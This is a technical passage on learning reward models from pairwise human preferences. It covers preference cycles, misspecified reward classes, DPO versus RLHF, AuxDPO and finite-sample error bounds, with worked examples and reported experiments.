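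A better algorithm can't fix this in general, because comparisons don't contain the missing information. For example, suppose two annotators compare two responses, A and B, and prefer A 60% of the time overall. Both annotators might have a reward gap of 0.405 in A's favour, or one might have a gap of 10 in A's favour and the other a gap of 1.386 in B's favour, which makes the average gap 4.3. Both cases produce the same data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that, for any algorithm, the error in the mean reward can be arbitrarily large for some pair of annotators, even with unlimited comparisons of two responses.

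The Borda ranking also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose Y beats X 60% of the time, X beats Z 85% of the time, and Y beats Z 70% of the time. The average win rates are 65% for Y and 62.5% for X. If we add a near-copy of Z that gets the same results, X rises to 70% and Y to 66.7%, so X overtakes Y even though preferences between them haven't changed. If choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, this reversal could not happen, because the same scores would fit every pair exactly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. In a small test with one prompt and language models as annotators, near-copies affected this weighted fit much less than the standard one.

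### The same target with a larger error

The best scores depend only on which pairs are compared and on the average win rates. Two sets of choices that match on both therefore lead to the same scores, even if only one has Bradley–Terry form. Pukdee and colleagues used this to separate error in the reward from error in the choice probabilities.

They created 16 random vectors, which served as both prompts and responses, and defined the true reward with a two-layer network. The reward model had the same architecture, so it could represent this reward. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model. For the other, they added up to 20 hidden cycles of three responses for each prompt. In each cycle they shifted the choices towards A over B, B over C and C over A by equal amounts, so that each response gained as many wins as it lost. The best-fitting reward stayed the same. Pukdee and colleagues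 report these averages over five runs:

| Training comparisons | Error in reward, Bradley–Terry data | Error in reward, data with cycles | Error in choice probability, Bradley–Terry data | Error in choice probability, data with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors are root-mean-square errors, and the probability errors are mean absolute errors. With 131,072 comparisons, both reward models were close to the same target, and the one trained on cyclic data was if anything slightly closer. Yet its predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the other model. More data did not reduce this extra error. Its size depends on how strong Pukdee and colleagues made the cycles, so it is not an estimate of the error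 to expect with human preferences.

### How common these preferences are

The strongest evidence of cycles comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots and rejected every scalar score at the 1% significance level. When choices are close to even, the preference KL that remains after fitting the best scalar score is about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic part of the log odds. This estimate was within about ten percent of the actual misfit. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also found inconsistent majorities among three of the chatbots in an Arena dataset, although one chatbot beat all the others.

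These results may not carry over to reward models, because the votes compare chatbots rather than individual responses. If the votes on different pairs of chatbots involve different prompts and users, a cycle can appear even though nobody has cyclic preferences about the answers to any single prompt. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it might not have to fit that cycle.

Testing individual responses is much harder, because it takes many votes on the same pair. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, warns that failing to find a cycle is not evidence that there is none, and offers a test that can provide evidence that no cycle exists. The paper's simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons for each pair, whereas preference datasets often have only one. Passing the test would show only that the majorities are consistent, and the example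 with uneven attention has consistent majorities but still no exact fit.

Careful individual judges may rarely contradict themselves. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare images from four generators, and found no cycles within any designer's judgements. Cycles in the group majorities were no more common than the 21.1% expected from random rankings, so there was no sign of factions with incompatible tastes. But the designers kept comparing until their rankings were settled, which may have removed inconsistencies, and judgements of images may differ from judgements of text.

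Cycles do appear when language models provide the labels. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more cycles than noise would explain, and predicted the models' choices better by assuming several competing orderings instead of one.

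People can disagree often even when a scalar reward fits their preferences. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could produce the last figure without any stable difference between the groups. Suppose all four annotators independently chose A with probability 80%, which a Bradley–Terry model can fit, and ties were impossible. The two pairs would then name opposite winners on 11% of the items where each pair agreed internally.

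Siththaranjan and colleagues offer clearer evidence of hidden context. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They fitted a model that gives each response a range of scores, and measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With a different shape for the score distributions, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the drop for the combined data is more informative than any single value.

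### Models that go beyond a single score

A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input and predicts $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s(A,B))$, where $s(B,A) = -s(A,B)$. It can fit the 80% cycle exactly by setting $s(A,B)$, $s(B,C)$ and $s(C,A)$ to 1.386, but it needs enough capacity to do so. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested two such models on sets of four responses, in which one response beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. A scalar reward can get at most five of the six pairs right. A general preference model that represented each response with two numbers failed to learn the cycle. A hybrid that separates an ordinary ranking from a cyclic part learned the dominant response faster and reached higher final accuracy.

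Without a scalar reward, the policy has no single number to maximise. If the model has to take both responses as input together, ranking ten candidates takes up to 45 evaluations instead of ten. Policy training also becomes a game, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proposes its Nash equilibrium as the goal, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 80% cycle, this policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

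Another option is to learn a separate reward for each annotator or group. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the reward model an annotator ID, or facts such as age and location if those facts predict people's tastes. This requires enough data from each person, and a new user has none. In the coffee simulation, they also recovered both tastes without IDs by fitting a mixture of two models. They had to know in advance that there were two groups, and the same approach failed in the sentence-length experiment.

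Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional approach keeps one model but gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version, response $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the model predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma_a$ marks a response that divides opinion. This version still can't represent a cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. A developer who wants to train a policy must also turn each distribution back into one number. The mean favours the average judgement, while a low quantile favours responses that few people strongly dislike.

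### When a single ranking may be good enough

A scalar reward can be useful without matching every choice probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise to every response and the noise has the same distribution for each, provided that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary carelessness may produce roughly this kind of noise. The noise in the Pell Grant example is different, because opinions vary much more about one response than about the other.

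Critics of RLHF often point out that it can fail to choose the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 55% of the vote. But everyone prefers B to C, so B averages a 72.5% win rate and the reward model scores it highest. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 45% of people rank A last.

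Xiao and colleagues argue that the problem often disappears in practice because most comparisons have only one label. Each recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and the Borda count becomes the number of opponents a response has beaten, so a response that has beaten all the others gets the highest score. This guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the population. In the example, if a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time. The guarantee is also of little use when each response appears in just one comparison.

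When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then always rank a Condorcet winner first. But this treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference, so the reward model no longer estimates how often people choose each response. The method gives up a low preference KL to guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first.

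*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the developers correct those labels or give them less weight. Their full curation process reached 84% agreement with human judgements on subjective items, compared with 76% for human annotation alone. This supports the process as a whole but doesn't show that the cycles were errors, since some may have come from people with different tastes.

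*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each response to open-ended questions and found that annotators often split over which response was better. Existing reward models' scores tracked average human ratings less well for the responses that divided people most. Xiao and colleagues propose a fairness criterion for when people disagree: the policy's distribution of responses should reflect the preferences of each subgroup. They prove that standard RLHF does not satisfy it.

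## What training finds when the true reward is outside the model class

When the true reward lies outside the model class, the reward model is misspecified. More data cannot bring its preference KL to zero, but training still converges to a definite limit. Most of the results below isolate the effect of the model class by assuming that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons are unlimited, and training always finds the best available weights.

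### The best fit depends on which pairs people compare

Halbert White's *Maximum likelihood estimation of misspecified models* (1982) shows that, under regularity conditions, a maximum likelihood estimate converges to the member of the model class with the lowest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the data. This applies to reward models because minimising the cross-entropy loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. As comparisons accumulate, the average loss of any score function approaches its expected loss, and the function in the class with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest preference KL. That function is the KL projection of the true reward onto the class.

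Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write this projection out for the implicit rewards of DPO. The same formula holds for a separate reward model with class $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotators prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is that pair's share of all comparisons.

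If the class contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once, and each pair's share of the data makes no difference as long as the compared pairs link all the responses. If it doesn't, fitting one pair better usually means fitting another worse, and the shares determine the trade-off. So two developers with the same annotators, the same network and unlimited data can get different reward models if they sample pairs differently.

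For a linear reward with features $\phi$, setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(p_{ij}-q_{ij})(\phi_i-\phi_j)=0,$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the model's predicted probability. The fitted model reproduces the average difference in features between winners and losers, but it may get any individual pair wrong. When every response has a feature of its own, the equation says that the model matches each response's win rate, which is the condition behind the Borda ranking.

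### A projection that reverses the top two responses

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses to one prompt, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts from a uniform reference policy with $\theta = 0$, so its implicit rewards are $(a, -a, 0)$ up to a constant, where $a = \beta\theta$. No value of $a$ gives the true gaps between the rewards.

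Suppose annotators compare only responses 1 and 3. The true rewards of these two responses differ by 1 and the model's rewards differ by $a$, so training sets $a = 1$. The learned rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 are then 1, −1 and 0, which ranks response 2 last although it is the best of the three. Annotators prefer response 2 to response 1 73% of the time, but the model predicts 12%. Testing on new comparisons of responses 1 and 3 would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts the preference rate for that pair exactly.

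As in the earlier example with correct facts, the restricted class links responses that nobody has compared, but here the link is wrong. Collecting the missing comparisons may not help, because the reversal only requires comparisons of 1 and 3 to be much more common than the others.

With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best $a$ solves

$$2\big[\sigma(2a)-0.269\big]+\big[\sigma(a)-0.731\big]-\big[\sigma(-a)-0.881\big]=0,$$

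where the three decimals are the true choice probabilities for 1 over 2, 1 over 3 and 2 over 3. This simplifies to $\sigma(2a)+\sigma(a)=0.694$, so $a \approx -0.43$. Response 2 is now first, but response 3 ranks above response 1, although annotators prefer response 1 in 73% of comparisons. The preference KL is 0.141 nats. Other mixtures give other answers:

| Share of comparisons: 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Fitted $a$ | Learned order, best first |
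|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.60 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.43 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.50 | 2, 3, 1 |

The true order is 2, 1, 3. No mixture of comparisons can produce it, because ranking 2 above 1 requires a negative $a$ and ranking 1 above 3 requires a positive $a$. If comparisons of 1 and 2 are as common as comparisons of 2 and 3, the top response changes when comparisons of 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the total.

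Training can make the policy worse. With $\beta = 1$ and $a = 1$, the probability of response 2 falls from 33% to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the average true reward falls for every positive $a$. The calculation uses exact choice probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noisy labels nor poor optimisation can explain the drop.

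### AuxDPO: extra variables that absorb the misfit

If the developer had known the true reward and trained the same one-parameter policy to maximise it with a large $\beta$, the result would have been $a = -0.5$. Gopalan and colleagues explain why this differs from the projection. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the reward matters only where small changes in the policy can exploit it. Increasing $\theta$ slightly makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely by the same amount, and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. The best $\theta$ therefore depends only on the gap between the rewards of responses 1 and 2.

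Their method, AuxDPO, adds these irrelevant quantities to the implicit reward during training. In the example, the fitted rewards become $(a+c,\,-a+c,\,d)$, which match the true rewards when $a=-0.5$, $c=1.5$ and $d=0$. The gap between responses 1 and 2 then fixes $a$ at −0.5 regardless of how often each pair is compared, as long as the compared pairs link all three responses. After training, the developer keeps the policy and discards $c$ and $d$.

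For a language model, AuxDPO uses one auxiliary variable for each response in the dataset, so $n$ comparisons add $2n$ variables. A penalty keeps these variables close to the directions that do not affect the best policy. Without the penalty, they could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. The theoretical guarantee is only approximate and requires a large $\beta$.

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two sources of training data. They then used two benchmarks to test whether each model gave a higher score to the better of two responses. AuxDPO beat ordinary DPO in all 12 combinations. They also had Llama 3.1 8B write answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The original model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, DPO reached 27.1% and AuxDPO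 39.3%. After training on other MMLU-Pro questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

Better scores alone don't show that misspecification was the problem. Experiments that trained only part of the network provide more relevant evidence. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when training could change only the last transformer block, or only small adapters within it, as expected if limited capacity is the problem. But it also helped when every weight was trainable, and it helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Since the true reward is unknown for these datasets, part of the gain may have another cause, such as auxiliary variables absorbing noise in the labels.

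### Four cases for RLHF and DPO

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a single class must represent both. Ordinary RLHF uses a separate class for each, and either may be too small. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when either, both or neither is too small. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the policy KL penalty, and call a policy class adequate if it contains the policy that maximises this objective.

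| | Adequate policy class | Inadequate policy class |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate reward class** | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
| **Inadequate reward class** | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not | They tie if the reward class equals the policy's implicit reward class; otherwise either may win |

When the reward and policy classes are both expressive enough, RLHF recovers the true reward and then maximises it. DPO arrives at the same policy because the optimal policy minimises the DPO loss, since its implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant.

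When the reward class can represent the true reward but the policy class can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF still maximises the right objective over the available policies. DPO instead looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts choices, which may not be the one that maximises this objective. In the counterexample, three responses have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The third response's features lie halfway between those of the other two, so its implicit reward must be the average of theirs. Favouring response 1 over response 3 therefore means favouring response 3 over response 2. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three the same reward, and DPO returns the uniform reference policy. RLHF can do better with a policy that nearly always chooses response 1, which gives up response 2 but almost never produces response 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the objective is 0.89 for RLHF and 0.67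 for DPO, compared with 0.96 for an unrestricted policy. In a similar example, Shi and colleagues also show numerically that online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses during training, does no better than standard DPO.

The result reverses if the same features restrict the reward model instead. The best linear reward is then constant, so RLHF returns the reference policy, which scores 0.67. An unrestricted policy trained with DPO can express the true rewards and scores 0.96.

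If the reward model class and the policy class are both inadequate but equivalent, RLHF and DPO minimise the same loss over the same reward functions, so they find the same reward and therefore the same policy. Online DPO can beat both because changing which pairs annotators compare changes which reward function in the class fits best.

When one class is strictly larger than the other, a better fit to preferences doesn't always give a better policy. In one construction, the reward class contains a single function, which ranks one of the good responses last. It fits preferences worse than DPO's uniform solution, as measured by KL, but leads to a better policy, with an objective of 0.73 instead of 0.67. In another, a larger reward class lets RLHF find a reward that fits better but lowers a constrained policy's objective by about five millionths. This refutes the claim that a more expressive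 reward model always helps, but the loss in this example is too small to matter in practice.

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a separate harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Training used the scorer's exact choice probabilities instead of sampled labels. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. The methods still differed when both were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a very weak reward model.

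In the unrestricted case, RLHF outperformed online DPO instead of tying with it as predicted, and its advantage widened as the experimenters scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. A possible reason, from their analysis, is that the online DPO objective matches the true one only up to an error that can grow with the size of the rewards. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of capacity, because freezing layers can make training harder as well as shrink the model class.

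### How much an unrealizable reward can cost

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound how far the RLHF policy's average true reward can fall below the best possible. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some linear reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward on every response. The shortfall is then at most $2\epsilon$, plus terms for finite data and the policy KL penalty. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the $2\epsilon$ term.

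The factor of two arises because the reward model can undervalue the best policy by $\epsilon$ and overvalue the chosen one by $\epsilon$. For example, if every modeled reward is within 0.05 of the true reward, the misfit can put the chosen policy's true reward at most 0.1 below the best policy's.

For DPO, the extra term is the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a multiple of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the best policy overall. Nika and colleagues conclude that a developer can make this term vanish by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, if the divergence stays bounded. They also assume that the policy class contains the best policy, which is the case where DPO has the advantage. In the three-response example with an inadequate policy class, DPO returns the uniform policy at every $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ doesn't help. Their comparison is between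 upper bounds, so the actual loss of either method may be much smaller.

### Why a scorer and a policy of similar size express different rewards

A reward model and a policy can start from the same pretrained network but compute reward differently. The reward model reads the whole response and then outputs one number. The policy assigns a probability to each token before seeing the tokens that follow, and its implicit reward is the sum of the log-ratios between those probabilities and the reference model's.

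Shi and colleagues spell out what this requires. For each partial response $s$, define

$$V(s)=\beta\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where $y$ is a completion of $s$ written by the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of the next token $t$ by $e^{(V(st)-V(s))/\beta}$, where $st$ is the partial response with $t$ added. It therefore has to represent how promising every unfinished response is. Even if $r$ is simple, $V$ can be complicated, because it averages over everything that might follow. In one of their examples, the reward is linear in the features of two tokens, but the correct adjustment to the first token may be a nonlinear function of its features. A linear reward model can represent that reward when a policy with the same features cannot.

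*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an even smaller example. Responses consist of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a response is valid if the first and last tokens match, so a scorer only has to compare two tokens. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third.

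A bigram policy's implicit rewards are too restricted to rank every valid sequence above every invalid one. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, and compare the valid sequences 010 and 111 with the invalid sequences 011 and 110. The policy's log-probability for each sequence is a term for the first two tokens plus a term for the last two. The valid pair and the invalid pair contain the same terms, so their total implicit rewards are always equal. The policy therefore cannot give both valid sequences higher rewards than both invalid ones.

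Dymetman also trained this policy directly on the correct validity reward. As the KL penalty weakened, a larger share of the policy's responses were valid, but they became less varied. At $\beta=0.2$, three sequences made up 97% of its output: 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta=0.1$, 000 alone made up 97%. This resembles the earlier example in which RLHF dropped one of two good responses to avoid the bad one. A transformer could easily follow this particular rule because it conditions on the whole partial response, but Dymetman cites proofs that standard autoregressive models also fail on some other simple validity rules.

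We can't tell which class is more expressive by counting trainable weights. If only the output layer is trained, a reward model has one trainable weight for each dimension of the internal state, while a policy has that many for every token in the vocabulary. The policy therefore has thousands of times more trainable weights, but they determine next-token probabilities rather than a score for the finished response.

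### A gap that capacity does not explain

Implicit rewards often rank new responses less accurately than separate reward models do. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this gap to a cause other than the policy's more demanding task.

They first tested whether a policy can recognise good responses only if it can write them. The task was to identify Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. These are easy to check but generally hard to find. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the policy generated no correct routes. This can happen because an implicit reward depends on how much more likely a response has become relative to the reference policy,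 and a correct route can become much more likely while still being too rare to appear. But ranking is less demanding than matching the true reward, so this doesn't show that the policy could reach a preference KL of zero.

Razin and colleagues then prove that the two kinds of model can generalise differently even when both fit the training data perfectly. They freeze the internal states and use one-token responses. The difference in log-probability between two tokens then depends only on their output weights, so training on a comparison changes only those weights. If neither token in a new pair appeared in training, the difference between their implicit rewards never changes, and the model's accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. A separate reward model uses the same output weights for every response, so what it learns can carry over to new tokens if good responses have similar internal states.

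For a single prompt, the policy could represent any ranking of the new tokens, because each has its own weights. The correct ranking is therefore in the model class, but nothing in training favors it. Unlike misspecification, which no amount of data can fix, this problem would be solved by comparisons that include those tokens.

An experiment with ordinary sentences gave a more extreme result. Razin and colleagues trained separate reward models and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. Both kinds ranked the original wording perfectly. On the paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones preferred the agreeing response only about 2% of the time.

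The contrast was weaker on UltraFeedback, with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Separate reward models tended to win when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the test shifted to mathematics or code. A difference in accuracy between RLHF and DPO is therefore weak evidence about which class contains the true reward.

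### Linear rewards and unanimous preferences

A restricted class can also cause trouble when annotators disagree, even if it can represent each person's values exactly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a setting it calls linear social choice, where each annotator's values are a linear function of known features and the learned reward must be linear too. It proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model can violate Pareto optimality, the principle that if everyone prefers A to B, A should rank higher. The fitted reward can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when another linear reward would agree with the majority on every pair. Many similar loss functions have the same defects, and the paper proposes a rule based on counting majority wins that avoids both.

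A linear reward model can learn to penalise a quality that every annotator wants. Suppose 60% of annotators strongly like formal language, 40% strongly dislike it, and everyone cares a little about accuracy. In one comparison, response A is one unit more formal than response B. In another, response C is two units more formal than D and also one unit more accurate. Formality decides both choices, so A and C each win 60% of the time, and the log odds are 0.405 in both cases. A linear reward with weight $f$ on formality and $g$ on accuracy must satisfy $f=0.405$ and $2f+g=0.405$, so $g=-0.405$. The model matches both win rates exactly but penalises accuracy. If annotators also compare responses that differ by one unit of accuracy alone, $g$ stays negative as long as those comparisons make up less than about 2% of the data and the other two kinds are equally common.

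### How common reversals can be

Constructed examples prove that the best fit can reverse people's rankings, so there is no guarantee that it preserves them. They don't show how often reversals occur, because the rewards, features and comparisons were chosen to produce one. The distance between the true reward and the model class makes a large difference.

Suppose annotators again follow a Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward, and some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of it on every response. That function has a preference KL of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, so the projection does too. Reversing an 80% preference gives a KL of at least 0.193 nats on that comparison, so such reversals can affect at most a share $\varepsilon^2/(2\times 0.193)$ of the comparisons. This limit is 2.6% for $\varepsilon=0.1$ but 65% for $\varepsilon=0.5$. In the example with true rewards of 1,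 2 and 0, no available reward comes closer than 0.75, so the formula gives more than 100% and doesn't rule out any share of reversals.

A large network with trainable features may come much closer to people's true reward than these one-parameter models do, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$ when the annotators are human. The limit also applies only to the kinds of pairs in the training data.

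## Error bounds for finite data and imperfect optimisation

The results so far mostly assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, but a developer has a fixed number of comparisons and stops training after a fixed number of steps. Several theorems bound how far the reward model can still be from the true reward after $n$ comparisons. Halving this bound takes twice as much data under some assumptions and more than anyone could ever collect under others. The theorems below assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar known model.

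### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Let $L(r)$ be the expected loss of a score function $r$, $\hat L(r)$ its average loss on the training comparisons, $\mathcal{R}$ the model class and $\hat r$ the trained reward model. Then

$$L(\hat r)-L(r^*) \;\le\; \underbrace{\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}L(r)-L(r^*)}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|L(r)-\hat L(r)\big|}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat L(\hat r)-\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\hat L(r)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

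The left-hand side is the preference KL, because the expected loss of the true reward $r^*$ is the entropy of the labels. The first two terms on the right come from Lemma 3.4 of *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Luo, Ge and colleagues assume there that training finds the exact minimum, and they do not study optimisation. Sun and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and add a quantity like the third term.

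The estimation term has a factor of two because the training loss may, by chance, understate the expected loss of the function that training selects and also overstate that of the best function in the class. If the approximation error is 0.02 nats, the training and expected losses differ by at most 0.03 for every function in the class, and training stops 0.01 above the minimum training loss, the preference KL is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.09 nats.

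More data shrinks only the estimation term. Enlarging the model class lowers the approximation term but raises the estimation term, because a larger class has more functions that can fit the training data by chance.

### Why the bounds use a truncated KL divergence

With finite data, the ordinary preference KL can be infinite on average. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, prove this with an example. Every input between 0 and 1 has a 50% chance of either label. The model class includes a function that is certain of one label on the lowest third of inputs and certain of the other on the highest third. A random training example agrees with this function one time in three, since it must fall in an outer third and get the matching label. All $n$ examples therefore agree with probability $3^{-n}$. The function then fits the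 training data perfectly, so training may select it even though its divergence from the truth is infinite. With ten examples this happens in only one of 59,049 datasets on average, but that still makes the average divergence infinite.

A reward model with finite scores never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but training can push it towards zero without limit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Nearly all of the $n$ comparisons are between the first two, and on average only one involves the third. There is exactly one such comparison about 37% of the time, and its label favours the worse response in 27% of those cases. A single label always fits better with a wider gap, so the best fit puts the third response infinitely far above the first. They prove that for any $n$ above 500, the excess loss can exceed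 any chosen figure with probability at least 0.09. (A correct label also produces an infinite gap, in the other direction.)

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's remedy is to cap the log-ratio inside the divergence at some number $B$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_B = p\,\min\!\Big(B,\ln\frac{p}{q}\Big) + (1-p)\,\min\!\Big(B,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big).$$

In the earlier example of an evenly split pair with a score gap of 20, truncating at $B=2$ reduces the divergence from 9.3 nats to 0.65. A small truncated divergence still guarantees that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones if $B$ is at least 2, but it can understate how large a confident mistake is. If a network's score gaps never exceed 5, truncating at $B=5.01$ changes nothing, because no predicted probability falls below $e^{-5.01}$.

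### A rate for smooth rewards

Sun and colleagues adapt Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's proof to reward models. Their theorem has these assumptions:

- A known, fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers between 0 and 1.
- The true reward is a function of the embedding with smoothness $\beta$. Smoothness 2 means roughly that the slope is bounded and changes at a bounded rate.
- The share of comparisons in which either response wins with probability below $t$ is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer nearly unanimous comparisons.
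- The reward model is a ReLU network of suitable size whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and are mostly zero.
- Training ends close enough to the global minimum of the training loss.

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the truncated preference KL is then at most a constant times $B\,D\,(\ln n)^2\,\phi_n$, where $D$ is the network's depth and

$$\phi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}.$$

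The exponent comes from balancing approximation error against estimation error. With $\beta=2$, $\alpha=1$ and $d=10$, a network needs about $M^{d/\beta}=M^5$ nonzero weights, ignoring logarithms, to approximate the true reward within $1/M$ everywhere. The approximation error in the KL is then about $1/M^2$, since the KL grows with the square of the score error. The estimation error is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons, or $M^5/n$. The two errors are equal when $M^7=n$, and each is then $n^{-2/7}$. Halving them takes $2^{3.5}$, or about 11, times as many comparisons and a network with about 5.7 times as many nonzero weights.

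The same calculation gives very different answers at other embedding dimensions:

| Embedding dimension | Data needed to halve $\phi_n$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times as much |
| 100 | 67 million times as much |
| 4,096 | $2^{1025}$ times as much |

The last figure is about $3.6\times10^{308}$, and 4,096 is the width of the internal state in Llama 3.1 8B. The theorem gives an upper bound that covers every reward of the given smoothness, including rewards that vary in all 4,096 directions at once, so the table is not a forecast. A real reward model may learn much faster. Dumoulin and colleagues steered a language model with 32,768 comparisons, which would be impossible if learning were as slow as the bound allows.

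The constants are also too large to be practical. One step of the proof uses a standard approximation theorem that gives a sufficient number of nonzero weights for a ReLU network. With $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, that number is more than $10^{17}$, no matter how loose the required accuracy is. The proof shows that the error goes to zero as the data and the network grow together, but a developer can't use it to decide how large either should be.

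The optimisation condition is also an assumption. Sun and colleagues require the gap between the final training loss and its global minimum to be at most a constant multiple of the final bound, so the requirement gets stricter as $n$ grows. Nobody can check this for a large network, because the global minimum is unknown. If training misses the target, the bound increases with the extra loss, by up to twice that amount in their version of the inequality.

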